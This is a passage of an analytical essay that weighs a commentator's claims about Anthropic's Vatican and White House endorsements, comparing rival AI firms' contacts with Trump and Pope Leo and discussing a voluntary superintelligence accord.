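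One of those differences nearly kept Anthropic away. Days before the event, Olah saw an advance copy of the encyclical and proposed pulling out, according to Hale. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) gives the same account, also from the New York Times. Leo had written that AI systems "do not undergo experiences" and do not feel joy or pain, but Anthropic considers it possible that its models are conscious. Olah still decided to attend because he felt responsible for voicing his concerns.

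Two participants told the newspaper that Olah and his team then privately lobbied the Pope's advisers to take machine consciousness seriously. Leo did not change his position. The line about joy and grief in Olah's speech therefore contradicted, or at least questioned, the document he had come to help present.

Malik could not have known any of this, because it was not public in June. It weakens his view that the visit was "never about constraint" but "about narrative", because a company that only wanted the photograph would not have considered giving it up over one paragraph. It also conflicts with the humility that Malik thought Anthropic was trying to present, since the company came to Rome with its own view and tried to persuade the Church of it. Hale, who admires the Pope, thinks this showed how little Silicon Valley understands religion.

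### Fears of "pope washing"

Others had suspected Anthropic of borrowing the Pope's reputation before Malik did. Before the encyclical came out, Religion News Service reported worries about "pope washing", which means appearing with religious leaders in the hope that customers will overlook a company's other conduct. In Anthropic's case, that conduct included work with American defence and intelligence agencies, and a $1.5 billion settlement with authors who said the company had trained its AI on pirated books. Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist who was in Rome that week, called the unease about Anthropic's presence a "valid concern". He feared the event might endorse the idea that superintelligent AI is acceptable as long as its makers understand what it is thinking.

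The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported similar criticism that the Vatican was tacitly giving a technology giant its "seal of approval", but added that the encyclical attacked such companies. Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, compared Olah's invitation to a papal audience for a head of state. Popes receive many leaders without approving of what they do. Boyd also praised Anthropic's "genuine goodwill and integrity".

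Camosy thought the Vatican would gain credibility too, because people in Silicon Valley would take the encyclical more seriously with Olah, one of the world's leading AI experts, on the stage. A senior Vatican source told National Catholic Reporter that the Church did not usually invite outsiders to these presentations, and that inviting Olah showed that it wanted to take part in discussions about AI.

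### Other companies with both endorsements

"No other AI company has done both," Malik writes of the President and the Pope. "That is no accident." But several rivals had done both, and most had been closer to Trump than Anthropic had.

Altman stood beside Trump at the White House in January 2025 to announce Stargate, a plan to build data centres. That September, Trump gave a dinner for technology leaders, as the White House's *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025) describes. The guests included Altman, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, but Amodei does not appear to have attended.

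The same companies had contacts in Rome. Fortune (2026) reports that Vatican representatives had been meeting privately with executives from Google, Microsoft and Cisco for years, and Religion News Service reports that Altman and Hassabis each had a private audience with Leo's predecessor, Francis. In November 2025, Leo addressed a conference on children and AI in the Apostolic Palace. Transformer's *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?* reports that executives from Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI attended.

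On 29 April 2026, less than six weeks before Malik's essay, representatives of Google, Amazon and Meta met Leo. Startmag's *How the Vatican engaged in dialogue with the American Big Tech companies*, a summary of a Politico investigation, describes a formal greeting of a few minutes, then several hours of talks with a senior Vatican official at the French embassy. The visitors were managers for countries such as France and Italy, not chief executives. In early May, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who works for OpenAI, discussed the future of work with Tighe at an event arranged by the American embassy. TechCentral.ie's *Tech giants lobbied Pope Leo XIV* (2026) treats these meetings as a subtle lobbying campaign.

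| Company | With Trump before 7 June 2026 | With a pope before 7 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei spoke at a summit that Trump attended | Olah spoke at Leo's presentation |
| OpenAI | Altman announced Stargate with him and came to his dinner | Altman had an audience with Francis, and executives attended Leo's conference |
| Google | Pichai came to his dinner | Hassabis had an audience with Francis, and managers greeted Leo |
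| Meta | Zuckerberg came to his dinner | Executives attended Leo's conference, and managers greeted him |

Anthropic was, however, the only big technology company at the presentation of the encyclical, as The Star's *Anthropic's Olah says AI must be guided from outside Big Tech* (2026) points out. A speech before a hall of cardinals is a far more public sign of favour than a brief greeting, so Malik was right that Anthropic had something from the Vatican that its rivals lacked. He was wrong to add the White House, where Anthropic was behind its rivals.

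### The September accord

Amodei's first private meeting with the President, a dinner on 27 September, came at a bad time. On 12 September Amodei had published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI, which Trump rejected in a series of posts. Constantin reports that Amodei's opponents had also sent the White House a document accusing him of "a long record of attacking Trump". On 25 September Anthropic lost its challenge to the supply chain designation in a federal appeals court. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) covers the dinner. Hours beforehand, Trump told reporters that on AI he was for "Let's go and let's win."

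The two supposed witnesses now disagreed. On 28 September, Pope Leo said that concerns about AI going rogue were not "fake news" and that people should take them seriously, according to ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026).

The next day, Amodei sat at a White House table with Trump, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Elon Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Their companies signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord sets out four layers of checks, including reviews by outside evaluators and independent board-level supervision. Trump considered it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

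TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that the agreement had no penalties for companies that broke their promises. They also appeared free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings secret. The event matched Malik's description much more closely than the April meeting had, with famous people around a table and few firm obligations. But Anthropic shared the occasion with its main competitors, so it could hardly use the photograph to look more responsible than they did.

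Trump also signed an executive order that day telling government agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He had complained that the word *artificial* made the technology sound "fake". The order justified the change by claiming that AI's growing abilities represented "a new era of Super Intelligence".

This name fits Malik's theory better than *Mythos* does. Researchers generally use *superintelligence* for AI that is far more capable than people, and many of the systems that agencies use are not. The name already contains an answer to the question of how capable such a system is, which is what Malik said about *manifest* and *divine*. It is also a wishful mnemonic in McDermott's sense, since it implies a program has an ability that somebody still has to demonstrate. Trump could order officials to use it, whereas Anthropic can only hope people will adopt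 its names. Musk and Zuckerberg had started using the new term, but TechSpot thought the public was very unlikely to follow.

### What the endorsements could vouch for

In March, before Malik wrote his essay, Camosy and other Catholic theologians and ethicists filed a brief in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Religion News Service reports. They argued that the "Church's moral vision" supported the company's refusal to give way. The brief was close to actual character testimony, and Malik could have cited it instead of a papal audience that Amodei seems never to have had.

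The theologians were qualified to judge that refusal because it was a moral position Anthropic had stated in public. Neither they nor the Pope had a comparable way to judge how many software flaws Mythos Preview had found or how safely it behaved. Malik was therefore right that the trust a company gains from such people can be unrelated to the claims it most needs to prove. Officials who had tested the model could say more about its abilities, but Malik was writing about the photograph.

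Malik was also right that a papal blessing is "not a check on the asker's behavior". The Vatican cannot inspect Anthropic's models or punish the company for ignoring an encyclical. Leo himself wrote that invoking ethics in the abstract was not enough, and asked for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and politicians who do their job. Malik asks for evidence and outside verification in his essay, but never calls for a law.
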